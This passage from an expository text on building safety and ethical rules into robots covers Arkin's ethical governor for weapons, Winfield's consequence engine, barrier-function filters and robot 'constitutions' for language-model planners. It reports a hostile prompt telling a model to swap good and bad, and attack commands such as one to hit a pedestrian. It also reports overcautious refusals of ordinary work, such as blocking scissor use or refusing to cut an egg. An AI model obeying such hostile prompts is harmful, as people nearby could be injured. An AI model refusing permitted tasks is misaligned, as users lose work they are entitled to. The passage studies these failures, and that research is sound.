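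Standard deontic logic also works poorly for rules about what to do after a breach, which robots need. Suppose a robot must not hit anyone, but if it does, it must hit gently. In the standard system, whatever an obligatory act logically implies is also obligatory. So if the robot is going to hit someone, it ought to hit gently, and because hitting gently implies hitting, it ought to hit. This contradicts the original ban. The philosopher James Forrester published this puzzle in 1984, using the example of a murderer who ought at least to murder gently. Engineers can avoid it by writing separate checks for separate conditions, one to keep the robot at a distance and another to limit its force if the distance check fails.

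### When rules conflict

In the standard system, O(p) and O(not-p) cannot both hold. If a programmer enters both, the system contains a contradiction, from which every conclusion follows, including that everything is obligatory. The usual remedy is to rank the rules, as Asimov did.

In "Runaround", the story that introduced the Laws, their ranking fails. Two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium. A gas near the selenium could destroy the robot. Speedy approaches, retreats from the danger, turns back to carry out the order, and ends up circling.

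Speedy circles because the Laws in the story work as forces of varying strength, not as a strict ranking. Under a strict ranking, the Second Law, obedience, would always override the Third, self-protection, and Speedy would have walked into the gas. But the men gave the order casually, which weakened the Second Law, and the manufacturer had strengthened the Third because the robot was expensive. If, for example, the order pulls Speedy forward with a constant strength of 4, and the danger pushes back with a strength of 100 divided by the square of the distance in metres, the two are equal at five metres. The push is stronger at shorter distances and the pull is stronger at longer ones, so the robot stays about five metres from the danger and never gets the selenium.

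Under a strict ranking of the Laws, Speedy would have destroyed itself over a casual order. Weighing them against each other avoids that but can leave a robot stuck between two goals. A common fix is to add randomness, as in iRobot's patent, where the vacuum turns to a random heading after a bump. In the story, one of the men frees Speedy by walking into danger, which triggers the First Law, and that law is strong enough to break the balance. No ranking of the Laws helps when a single law conflicts with itself, for example when two people are in danger and the robot can reach only one.

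Robin Murphy, the rescue-robot specialist, and David Woods, who studies how people work with automation, thought that Asimov's Laws put the responsibility in the wrong place. A robot is legally a product, so when it injures someone, investigators look for the person who built, instructed or failed to supervise it. In 2009 they proposed three alternative laws:

1. People may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of robot and humans meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
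2. A robot must respond to people in a way that fits their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that this allows a smooth transfer of control to others and is consistent with the other two laws.

The first law is explicitly a duty on people. The other two describe robots, but in practice they are instructions to designers about what to build. The law about roles is the easiest to turn into software, at least in part. A designer can list who may give which orders and make the robot check who is giving them, a check the hijacked Ecovacs vacuums needed. The robot might obey its owner, politely refer a visitor to the owner, and ignore a hacker.

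Designers have to decide in advance when control transfers to a person and when it may not. Murphy and Woods cite aircraft whose software blocks some of the pilot's commands because a human has too little time to react. They also wanted robots to carry recorders like an aircraft's black box. Their laws are more practical than Asimov's, but a robot still cannot measure "appropriate" or "highest", so engineers would have to write specifications for these words too.

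### Can software apply the law of war?

Distinction, the duty to attack only military targets, partly depends on recognising objects. Machines can do some of this, because a warship's radar has a characteristic signal and a tank has a characteristic shape. But the law also classifies people by what they are doing and what they intend. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender" or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target. A civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting and regains it afterwards. A person's legal status can therefore change within seconds, even though their clothes stay the same.

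A programmer could use raised hands and a dropped rifle as a stand-in for surrender. This test would miss a soldier with a broken arm, or a crew trying to give up from inside a vehicle. Enemy soldiers could also fake the gesture. The protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't set the numerical threshold for doubt that software needs. The roboticist Noel Sharkey has argued that the law has no definition of a civilian that programmers could translate into code, because the protocol mainly defines civilians by what they are not.

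Commanders can avoid much of this difficulty by using the weapon only against objects that are military by nature, in places where civilians are unlikely to be. A torpedo that attacks only submarines can be useful even if it can't recognize surrender. The machine's rule then permits fewer attacks than the law does, which is usually the safer way to err. This solution is incomplete because most military vehicles have people in them, and those people can surrender too.

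Proportionality is harder because it depends on whether civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage. Sharkey separates choosing the weapon and angle that will harm the fewest civilians, which software can help with, from deciding whether the attack is worth that harm. The argument against computing the second decision is that a program needs a common scale to compare two quantities, and civilian lives and military advantage have none. The law does not supply one and relies instead on the judgment of a reasonable commander. The advantage also depends on the wider plan. Destroying a bridge may matter a great deal, or not at all if the enemy has already crossed. Any ratio a program produced would therefore only reflect values that somebody had entered.

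This argument is convincing against a weapon that is said to calculate the right answer by itself. It is weaker as an argument against using software at all, because human commanders also lack a common scale. They still make the judgment, and others can ask them to justify it.

The military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in 2013 that a weapon does not have to make the whole judgment. A commander can decide in advance how much civilian harm would be acceptable for a given kind of target, and the weapon can then check its own estimate against that limit. Such a rule might permit an attack only if all of these hold:

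- the target matches an approved type, such as a mobile air-defence radar;
- the target is inside an approved area;
- the approved period has not run out;
- the estimated number of civilians within the weapon's blast radius is no higher than the commander's limit.

On every line, the software compares two quantities of the same kind. The commander already weighed lives against military advantage when choosing the last limit, so nobody has to program a definition of "excessive".

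The commander's judgment can go out of date. If the radar's crew has switched sides or the battle has moved on, the military advantage may have disappeared, and even a few civilian deaths would be excessive, but the weapon would still apply the old limit. A careful commander would therefore choose a limit that would be acceptable even if the attack achieved little, and would keep the approved period short. This seems workable over an empty desert for half an hour with a limit of zero. Near a town, a weapon with a limit of zero would probably cancel most attacks, and commanders would be under pressure to raise the limit. The reported limits on civilian deaths for strikes on junior militants in Gaza suggest how commanders can come to treat a maximum as an allowance.

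The last line of the rule also depends on counting people from the air, including people inside buildings. If a weapon can't estimate who is near the target, it can't apply the limit, so its commander has to make the whole assessment before launch and choose a place and time where the result is unlikely to change before impact.

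## Placing the rule between decision and action

Engineers could build a specification into the planner, the software that chooses what the machine does next, but they can't easily confirm that a large planner or a trained model will always follow it. They could instead use a command filter, a separate component between the planner and the actuators that passes, changes or blocks each proposed action. The Roomba's Safe mode is a simple command filter that can override a program's drive command at the top of a staircase.

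A filter can be much simpler than the planner because it only has to check actions, not generate them. It works only if every command passes through it. Researchers have also built filters for harder norms than "do not fall down the stairs", including the law of war and the duty to rescue someone.

### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech designed the ethical governor for weapons that choose their own targets. The US Army Research Office funded the work with a three-year, $300,000 grant, according to Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots*. Arkin borrowed the name from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine's speed within limits. Whenever the robot's controller proposes an attack, the governor determines whether to set a variable called permission-to-fire to true.

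The governor needs four inputs:

- the attack that the controller proposes;
- labels from the robot's perception system, such as "combatant", each with a number for how certain the label is;
- a set of stored constraints;
- any outside intelligence that arrives over the military network.

The software turns this information into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is within the kill zone". A target counts as identified only if the certainty of its label exceeds a threshold set before the mission.

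Each constraint is either a prohibition or an obligation. Prohibitions from the law of war stay in the system from one mission to the next, and changing them takes permission from two people. Rules of engagement, which can forbid or require an attack, apply to a single mission. Every constraint has a description in English for the operator and a logical formula for the software. The formula that protects cultural property is:

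TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

If both parts are true, the prohibition applies. The governor checks the prohibitions first and blocks the attack if any one of them applies. If none does, it checks for an obligation, which is an order to attack that kind of target, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". Without an obligation, it blocks the attack even if the attack would be legal.

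This default protects some people better than others. The software does not fire if the target's identity is uncertain, but its prohibition on attacks near landmarks does not protect a hospital that is missing from the map and that the sensors don't recognise. A similar error occurred over Kuwait, when the Patriot computer treated a missing reply as evidence about the aircraft.

### Choosing a weapon: the convoy and the taxi

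When the constraints allow an attack, another part of the governor tries to limit the harm to civilians. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and searches through the positions from which the aircraft could release it. It rejects any position that would break a prohibition, estimates the deaths and damage for the rest, and keeps the position with the least harm. It then checks that harm against a table with five levels of military necessity, which people assign to the target, and four levels of collateral damage. The table allows no collateral damage at necessity 1, "low" damage at 2, and "high" damage at 5. If the harm is too great, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable, it blocks the attack.

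The group tested this in a simulator with an uncrewed aircraft that carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. In one scenario, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy inside its kill zone. There is a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north, and a parked taxi to the south. The controller proposes an attack. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and the rules of engagement require an attack, so the governor next evaluates the weapons.

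The governor starts with the GBU-12, a bomb that has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy in the simulator. Some release positions would damage the hospital, which the law of war forbids. Others would damage the apartment building, which is too much harm for a target with a necessity rating of 2. The governor finds a position that spares both buildings and permits the attack, although the bomb may kill the people in the taxi.

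The governor accepts the first weapon that passes, so it never tests whether a Hellfire would have spared the taxi. In the simulator, a Hellfire has a 20% chance of success against the convoy and harms civilians within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb. If the shots are independent, four Hellfires have about a 59% chance of at least one success. A careful commander might or might not prefer those odds to killing the taxi's passengers, but the order of the search already determines the choice. The designers also decided that deaths in a taxi could count as "low" damage.

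In another scenario, enemy fighters gather in a cemetery for a funeral. The controller proposes an attack, but the governor blocks it and reports the reason, which is that a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark.

These scenarios showed that software can apply encoded rules to a proposed attack and explain a refusal, but not how often it would be right in a war. The group had made up the weapon figures and the table of acceptable damage for the demonstration, and had programmed the controller to propose an attack on every enemy it identified. Above all, the design depends on another system to accurately identify who and what is on the ground.

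### Overrides and the responsibility advisor

Arkin also wanted a record of who was responsible for each use of the weapon. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a responsibility advisor, a program that an operator must complete before a mission. It checks the operator's identity and training, and the operator then selects a mission that a commander has already approved. The advisor presents each obligation to use force in plain English, with related cases from the news, and the operator must accept the obligations one at a time. It also lists any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility.

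During the mission, one operator can override the governor to stop an attack immediately, but it takes two people, ideally the operator and a superior, to permit an attack that the governor has blocked. Both must first read and acknowledge each constraint they are about to break, and the system notifies higher authorities and military lawyers. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it might be wiser to leave out the override that permits force, so that the system could only err by not firing.

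The final decision is expressed as an "exclusive or", which means that an override reverses whatever the governor decided. Building this literally, with a single override signal, would create a dangerous fault. If an operator tried to stop an attack just as the governor withdrew permission by itself, the override would turn the governor's "no" into a "yes". The two-person requirement should prevent this, but separate signals for "stop" and "permit" would be safer.

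In a small test of the advisor, one of the experimenters played an untrained user through two missions, and the program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. The group had not yet measured whether the advisor made anyone follow the law more closely. This is a serious gap, because people routinely click through computer warnings, and the Patriot crews show how readily operators trust a system they have learned to rely on.

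### Would such a machine behave better than soldiers?

Arkin's case for the governor starts from how people behave in war. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a 2006 survey by the US Army's Surgeon General of soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, by needlessly damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. If a comrade injured or killed an innocent person, only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines agreed that they would report it.

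Arkin thinks a robot could behave better than human soldiers, though not perfectly, and gives six reasons. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is uncertain. It could have better sensors than a person and combine information from more sources in the time available. It has no fear or anger. It could avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which Arkin says partly caused the US warship *Vincennes* to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It could also monitor the soldiers around it and report violations.

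The argument about self-protection is the most convincing. A Patriot battery with nobody in it could have waited before firing at the Tornado, at the risk of losing some equipment, and the computer would probably have corrected its mistake. But the same incident counts against the argument about scenario fulfillment, because the crew's false belief came from the computer. The survey shows that soldiers often fall short, but there are no equivalent figures for robots.

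Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, objects that the governor is only a "back-end system" with no sensors of its own, which depends on information from systems that other people have yet to invent. Without them it cannot tell a grandmother in a wheelchair from a tank. Sharkey goes too far in saying that it has no inference engine, since the prototype included a small logic interpreter, though this could only draw conclusions from labels it received. Trained vision models can now easily tell a wheelchair from a tank, but they help much less with harder cases, such as whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer guarding his animals. The problem arises even with equipment. Israel's Harpy munition can identify a hostile radar but can't tell whether the radar is on the roof of a school.

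Sharkey also criticises the vocabulary. Arkin's design includes a component that models "guilt" as a number, which rises when an attack does more damage than the software predicted. Above a set limit, the robot stops using its weapons. Sharkey compares this to a thermostat and proposes the name "weapons disabler". The component could still be a useful safeguard, since a robot that has just underestimated the damage may well do so again. But a legislator who hears that a weapon can feel guilt will probably expect it to do far more than stop firing at a set limit.

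Peter Asaro's objection in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) would apply even if the sensors were perfect. Asaro separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make these decisions acceptably from the moral question of whether it should make them at all. In Asaro's view, the law of war requires combatants to consider the lives at stake, not just to calculate correctly, and a program that applies rules does not consider anything. Asaro therefore wants a treaty requiring a person to make an informed decision about those lives each time force is used. A person who approves a list of targets without the time or information to assess them would not meet this standard either.

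In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin concedes that the governor is a set of "baby-steps" rather than something an army could use, and that a human must always bear responsibility for a weapon. He supports a moratorium until researchers find out whether such weapons can protect civilians better than soldiers do, but thinks a permanent ban would be premature. He suggests there might even be a moral duty to use the weapons if they turned out to save lives.

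Arkin (2015), in *Counterpoint*, limits the proposal to narrow missions in wars between states, with robots working alongside human soldiers. His examples are clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone. Guarding an empty strip of land is easier because almost anyone there is an intruder, but clearing rooms is still hard because families live in houses and a robot may have a second or two to tell a frightened resident from a gunman.

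Better technology could overcome Sharkey's main objection but not Asaro's. If a weapon with a governor killed half as many civilians as soldiers did in the same conditions, Arkin would want armies to use it, but Asaro would still want to ban it. Nobody has made that comparison, so Arkin's claim remains a prediction.

### Has anyone fielded it?

No armed force is known to have fielded the governor. In an interview with Weng (2017), *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, Arkin said the group had never meant the system for field use and that the project had ended around 2010. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers on such projects hand in their work and get "little or no feedback".

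The military may have had little reason to want it. The project's final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), describes an online survey of soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the public, in which 59% of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. An army might reasonably worry about a weapon that refuses a lawful order because of a mistaken label.

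The idea has had more success outside weapons. In a 2017 survey of the field published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Arkin describes a version for people with early Parkinson's disease, which can stiffen the face and make a patient seem cold to a caregiver. A small humanoid robot intervenes when patient and caregiver start to treat each other badly, following rules from occupational therapy manuals. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School used similar constraints to keep uncrewed undersea vehicles out of forbidden areas. In the same survey, Arkin estimated that battlefield use of such software was probably "a decade or two away".

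### Winfield's consequence engine

The governor places no requirements on a robot that stays still, so it cannot apply the part of Asimov's First Law that forbids letting a person come to harm through inaction. To apply that part, software has to compare what will happen if the robot acts with what will happen if it doesn't.

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a component to make this comparison and called it a consequence engine. The engine has a model of the robot and its surroundings. For each move the robot could make next, it simulates what the robot and everyone nearby would do, using simple assumptions about where people are heading. It then scores the outcomes. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) lists the measures as how close any human comes to danger, how close the robot comes to danger, and how close the robot gets to its goal.

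An ethical rule then limits the robot's choice. If all moves are equally safe for the human, the robot chooses as usual, avoiding danger to itself. Otherwise, the engine allows only the moves that are safest for the human, even if they put the robot at risk.

For example, suppose a person is walking towards a hole, and the consequence engine scores a fall as 10, a collision as 4 and no harm as 0. If the robot drives on to its goal or stands still, it scores 0 but the person scores 10. If it moves into the person's path, the two collide and both score 4. The engine selects this move because 4 is the best available result for the person, whereas a filter that only prevented collisions would block it.

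The researchers tried this with e-pucks, wheeled robots about the size of a coffee cup. One robot, the rescuer, carried the engine, and another played the human by driving towards a "hole" in the arena. The rescuer only had to get in front of the "human", whose ordinary collision avoidance then made it turn away. The rescue worked reliably when one human was in danger.

The researchers then added a second "human" heading for the hole at the same time. In 33 runs, the robot saved both in 3, only one in 16 and neither in 14 (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, 2015). It never fell into the hole itself.

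| "Humans" saved | Runs out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

Many of the failures came from dithering. *On internal models, part 2* (Winfield, 2014) shows a run in which the robot wavers between the two humans until both fall into the hole. The engine repeats its whole comparison about twice a second without taking its previous choice into account. Suppose the left-hand human is 50 centimetres from the hole and the right-hand one 51. The robot turns left. Half a second later both have moved closer, and a small measurement error makes the right-hand one seem nearer. The robot turns right, undoing its progress toward the left-hand one. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but a robot that had picked either human at random and kept going would often have saved one.

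The obvious fix is to make the robot stick with its choice unless another becomes better by a clear margin. This would reduce the dithering, but the programmer would have to accept that the robot will sometimes abandon a person it could have saved. The ethical rule ranks humans above robots, so it doesn't determine which of two equally endangered people the robot should help.

Winfield calls the result "minimally ethical" and doesn't claim it would satisfy an ethicist. But the experiment does show a physical robot giving up its own safety for another's. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) point out that most earlier work on robot ethics was theoretical or, like Arkin's, tested only in simulation. Their later version controlled small humanoid robots and also covered obedience to orders.

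The arena was much simpler than a home. It had one kind of danger, and the "humans" drove in predictable directions and turned away when something blocked them. A toddler near a staircase might walk around the robot, or trip over it. According to the trade magazine Elektor, Winfield says the approach works only if the robot senses the world well enough to set up its internal model accurately. If the model is wrong about where a person is going, the robot may get in the way of someone who was never in danger.

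### Control barrier functions

Many safety norms require only that some quantity, such as the distance to a person, stay above a limit. Control engineers enforce these norms without simulating different futures. They use a control barrier function, a formula that turns the limit into a restriction on the robot's next command.

The engineer first defines a safety margin, h, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. To keep a robot at least half a metre from a person, h is the distance between them minus 0.5 metres. The filter then requires

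dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to how much of it is left. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate does too, so h never becomes negative.

Suppose a robot is 1.5 metres from a person who is standing still, and α is 1 per second. The margin h is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 metre. If the robot drives straight at the person with speed v, the margin shrinks at that speed, so dh/dt = −v. The condition becomes −v ≥ −1.0, so v can be at most 1.0 metre per second. If the planner requests 1.5 metres per second, the filter reduces it to 1.0. The limit falls to 0.5 metres per second when the robot is 1 metre away, and to 0.1 metres per second at 0.6 metres.

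Unlike Arkin's governor, which could only allow or refuse an action, the filter can modify a command, usually by running a small optimisation program to find the permitted command closest to the one requested. If the planner commands 1.5 metres per second at an angle of 30 degrees to the line between robot and person, the robot would move towards the person at about 1.3 metres per second and sideways at 0.75. The filter cuts the approach speed to 1.0 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the robot slows a little and swings wider. At 60 degrees, the approach speed is only 0.75 metres per second, so the filter leaves the command unchanged.

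The value of α determines how late the robot starts to slow down. With α at 1, a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second begins to slow two metres from the person and has to brake at 1.5 metres per second squared. With α at 2, it keeps its full speed until it is 1.25 metres away and then has to brake at 3 metres per second squared. The humanoid in the previous section's example could brake at only 2 metres per second squared, so it would cross the limit even though the formula rules this out. The guarantee holds only if the robot can carry out the filter's commands, so engineers use more elaborate versions that take braking and delays into account.

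A moving person can make the condition impossible to meet. If the person in the example walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the margin shrinks at that rate even when the robot stands still. To satisfy the condition, the robot has to back away at 0.6 metres per second. If there is a wall behind it, no safe command exists, so the engineer must decide in advance which limit to relax. A person standing in a doorway causes a milder problem. The filter stops the robot half a metre away, and the robot waits there indefinitely unless the planner finds another route.

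### Filters for robots run by learned models

Command filters have become more important as trained models take over the planning. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and outputs movements for the robot's arm. Its code contains no safety rules to inspect. A barrier function can still filter the movements, because it uses only the movement and the positions of the things around the arm, not the model's reasons for choosing it.

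In December 2025, Songqiao Hu and colleagues described AEGIS, a barrier-function layer that engineers can add to an existing model without retraining it. In tests on tasks with obstacles, they reported a 59% improvement in obstacle avoidance. The robot arm also completed 17% more tasks, presumably because collisions often ruin the task. This suggests that safety filters need not make robots less useful, though working at a crowded table is easier than working in a room full of people.

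The hardest part is often deciding what to measure. An ordinary distance limit allows a robot to hold a cup of water above a laptop because the two aren't touching. In work published in 2025, Lukas Brunke and colleagues used a language model to identify unsafe combinations of objects in a kitchen, such as water over electronics. Their software converted each combination into a region that the robot's arm had to avoid while holding the object, and a barrier function kept the arm out. This method mathematically guarantees that the arm avoids those regions if the robot's measurements are right, but the language model may have missed some hazards. Rules that engineers give to such a model in words, including robot constitutions, have the same weakness.

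Some hazards are hard to describe as regions. In 2025 Kensuke Nakamura, Lasse Peters and Andrea Bajcsy trained one model to predict what a robot's camera would show after each movement, and another to recognise when those predictions showed a failure. Their filter intervenes when the planner's next action would lead to a failure that the robot could no longer avoid. It kept a robot arm from spilling the contents of an open bag, a hazard that would be hard to specify as a distance. The filter resembles Winfield's consequence engine, with a simulator that is learned instead of programmed. It covers many more situations, but engineers lose the firm guarantee because both models can be wrong.

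In factories the quantities are already settled, and Parma and colleagues used barrier functions to apply the ISO distance rule in their simulations.

### Which filter suits which norm

A barrier function is the best choice for a norm about a smoothly changing quantity that the robot can measure, such as distance, speed, force or gripper temperature. It is also the easiest of these designs to check, because the rule is one line of mathematics. It is no use for a norm like "do not attack a hospital", where slightly reducing the breach has no value.

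A filter like Arkin's suits rules that depend on categories and permissions. The Ecovacs vacuums that strangers took over could have used a very small one that blocked remote driving unless the owner had approved the person in control. A machine can easily check the facts in such a rule, and a mistaken refusal does little harm. In a weapon, the filter is only as reliable as the labels it receives, so the case for it is strongest for limits such as boundaries and protected sites on a map.

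A robot with a duty to prevent harm needs something like the consequence engine, because it has to compare acting with doing nothing. This design is the most ambitious and the least dependable. A home robot might use it for a few well-understood dangers, such as a child approaching a staircase.

A machine could contain all three, but their rules can conflict. Winfield's robot saved the "human" by moving into its path. A barrier function that kept the robot half a metre away from people would have blocked the rescue. Engineers would have to let the consequence engine reduce that margin in an emergency, but a false alarm could then send the robot into someone who was safe. That risk is probably acceptable for a light, slow robot but probably not for a heavy humanoid, for which the safer design would keep the barrier in place and have the robot shout a warning.

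## Giving rules in words to robots run by AI models

A programmer had to turn each legal rule into a formula before Arkin's governor could apply it. Engineers can give the same rule in a sentence to a robot run by a language model, but the model may not follow it.

### How a sentence reaches the motors

A language model takes in text and generates more text. Developers train a vision-language model on pictures as well, so it can answer questions about a photograph. Such a model can plan a robot's actions if engineers give it an image from the robot's camera, a request and a list of things the robot can do.

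Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, is a planner of this kind. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers register the robot's abilities as "tools", such as a navigation program or a vision-language-action model. If someone asks for a snack, the planner might call the navigation tool to reach the counter, check on video that the robot has arrived, and then call the vision-language-action model, which works out the movements for picking up the popcorn.

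There are three ways to give such a robot a written rule. The simplest is to put it in the instructions that the planning model receives with every request, where an owner can read it and change it in seconds. Engineers can also train the model on examples of obeying the rule, which changes the model but leaves no sentence that anyone can inspect or delete. The third way is to give the rule to another model, which reviews each planned step before the robot carries it out. This is a command filter like Arkin's governor, but its rules are written as sentences instead of formulas.

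### AutoRT's constitution

*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind system that included a list of written rules, which the team called a robot constitution, in its instructions for both proposing and reviewing robots' tasks. To collect training data, 53 robots in four office buildings attempted about 77,000 small tasks over seven months. One model described the scene in front of a robot, and a language model proposed tasks. A language model with different instructions then reviewed each task and either rejected it or assigned it to a control program or a human operator.

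The list opens with an edited version of Asimov's Laws. Ahn and colleagues removed the clause about harm through inaction because their robots could do so little. They also ranked self-protection above obedience, since people were likely to request tasks that would damage a robot. Safety rules come next, such as the ban on sharp objects, followed by rules describing the robot's body, which had one arm and could lift nothing heavier than a book.

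These rules are broad. In one test, the reviewer refused to let a robot cut paper with scissors, citing the rule against sharp objects. A ban on all sharp objects is easier to apply than a rule about using them safely, but it prevents a lot of useful work.

Ahn and colleagues judged 31 of a sample of 259 proposed tasks unsuitable, either because they were unsafe or because the robot couldn't do them. The reviewer rejected 17 of these and wrongly approved the other 14. It also rejected 28 of the 228 suitable tasks. The 14 wrongly approved tasks were all ones that a person would perform by remote control, and the operators refused them.

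The team also set up five scenes with people, sharp items or lifelike toy animals, and removed the constitution from one or both sets of instructions.

| Who had the constitution | Suitable tasks among those approved |
|---|---|
| Neither model | 5 of 34 (15%) |
| Only the reviewer | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Only the proposer | 26 of 39 (67%) |
| Both | 25 of 30 (83%) |

The text of the rules mattered. A reviewer without them didn't help, since 18% of the proposals were suitable before its review and 15% after. But even when the rules were included for both proposing and reviewing tasks, one in six approved tasks was unsuitable.

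Besides the stop button and a joint-force limit that paused the robot, Ahn and colleagues required someone to keep the robots in sight unless a barrier closed off the area. Staff also removed dangerous objects from the rooms in advance, so the rule about knives rarely applied in normal operation. The constitution affected only which tasks the robots attempted, not how the arm moved. A conventional scripted program controlled the arm in about 95% of attempts.

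### Generating rules from pictures of danger

Ahn and colleagues wrote their constitution by hand, so it covers only hazards they thought of. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) instead generates rules from data, and presents the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of test questions for comparing constitutions.

The researchers started with ordinary camera images of homes and offices. A vision-language model suggested a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator added it to the picture. The vision-language model then wrote several contexts for the scene, good and bad instructions for each, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The contexts matter because picking up the chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot and wrong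 for a robot butler.

The team based other questions on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals. In one question, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the model has to judge the instruction to skip the guard. Another group of questions presents dilemmas, some from science fiction. People labelled 1,140 of the test items as desirable or undesirable. The "alignment rate" is how often a model's answer matches the human label.

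The process produced far too many rules for one constitution. To shorten the list, software checked the rules one by one and kept a rule only if it was new and didn't conflict with those already kept. A language model then amended the remaining rules by repeatedly inventing a situation in which a rule would give a bad answer and rewriting the rule to cover it. Asimov's First Law, for example, could stop a robot surgeon from making the first cut, so the model added a phrase about minimising harm.

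The team compared 339 constitutions on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also repeated the test with a hostile prompt that told the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution.

| Constitution | Normal prompt | Hostile prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws after ten amendments | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| 128 rules generated from science fiction | 83.9% | 79.6% |
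| 128 rules generated from images, after ten amendments | 87.7% | 80.9% |

With the normal prompt, the best generated constitution scored only about four percentage points higher than no constitution. The three words "Do no harm" scored 86.3%. Evidently, most of the knowledge was already in the model, and the constitution did little more than get the model to use it.

Constitutions helped more under the hostile prompt, though the row without a constitution exaggerates the benefit. That model had no rules to fall back on, and the researchers asked it a different question, whether the instruction was undesirable. Comparing the constitutions with each other is fairer, and the long ones did much better than Asimov's. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that this is because specific rules leave less to interpretation. A model that has good and bad reversed can still apply "Do not exit the fenced area",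 but not "avoid harm".

The best constitution runs to about 298,000 characters, as long as a short novel. Few owners would read it, although being readable is supposed to be a main advantage of written rules. The science-fiction version is about one-seventeenth as long and does nearly as well against the hostile prompt. Ten rounds of amendments made the Three Laws perform worse on both tests, although the amendment about surgery looks like an improvement.

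Sermanet and colleagues also proposed a "safety brain", a separate, protected module that would check every instruction against the constitution before it reached the robot's body. They didn't build it, but they tried the check on seven commands from successful attacks on a model driving a car, such as one to hit a pedestrian. Several constitutions blocked all seven. This is weak evidence because every command was bad, so a checker that blocked everything would have got the same score.

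### "I should avoid harming living things"

This sentence is rule 29 in a constitution that the team tested over live video. A user pointed a camera at a chopping board and asked whether to use the knife on whatever was there. The model allowed the cut when it was a banana but refused when it was a hand, citing rule 29 and suggesting moving the hand off the board. No programmer had written a branch for hands on chopping boards, which LADYBIRD's decision tree would have needed.

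The model also refused to let the user cut an egg, because it counted the egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues point out that people disagree about this, but an owner who wants to cook an egg would probably consider the refusal a malfunction. In another trial, the model refused to cut a banana because a different rule protected fragile items.

A harder case is a wasp landing beside a child who is allergic to stings. Killing the wasp harms a living thing, but leaving it alone may put the child at risk. Rule 29 doesn't rank these harms, so the robot's action depends on what the model learned in training about wasps, children and allergies. The robot would probably protect the child, but because of that training rather than the rule. An engineer could add "human life comes first", but would then need another exception for a robot asked to kill a neighbour's dog because it might bite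 someone.

### Rules about the robot's own body

A written rule can also fail because the model doesn't recognise what the rule applies to. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues tested this with ASIMOV-2.0, a new version of the benchmark, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). They gave models a picture and rules about a particular robot, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and asked them to point to objects the robot could safely handle.

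Every model broke the rules in at least 30% of cases. In one example, the gripper was not allowed to hold anything that would tip over in its grasp, and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all picked unsafe places to grip. They had been given the rule in plain English, but to follow it they had to judge an object's balance from a photograph. The best models averaged 92% at naming the most likely injury in a written scenario, but reached only 74% at predicting whether a given action would make that injury more or less likely.

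Training reduced rule violations. Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini model for robots further on just 200 examples in which the model lists each object, marks whether the rule allows it, and only then answers. They then penalised the model whenever it pointed at a forbidden object. The resulting model had a lower violation rate than any of the other models. However, the examples came from the same process as the test questions, so the gain may be smaller in a real kitchen.

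Those models are now more than a year old. With ER 2, DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, another version that tests the planner instead of a single answer. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, explains that it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe calls to the action model and asks a person for help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 follows safety instructions better than its predecessor and rival models. ER 2 also stopped a humanoid when someone came near and restarted it once the area was clear.

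### Orders a robot should refuse

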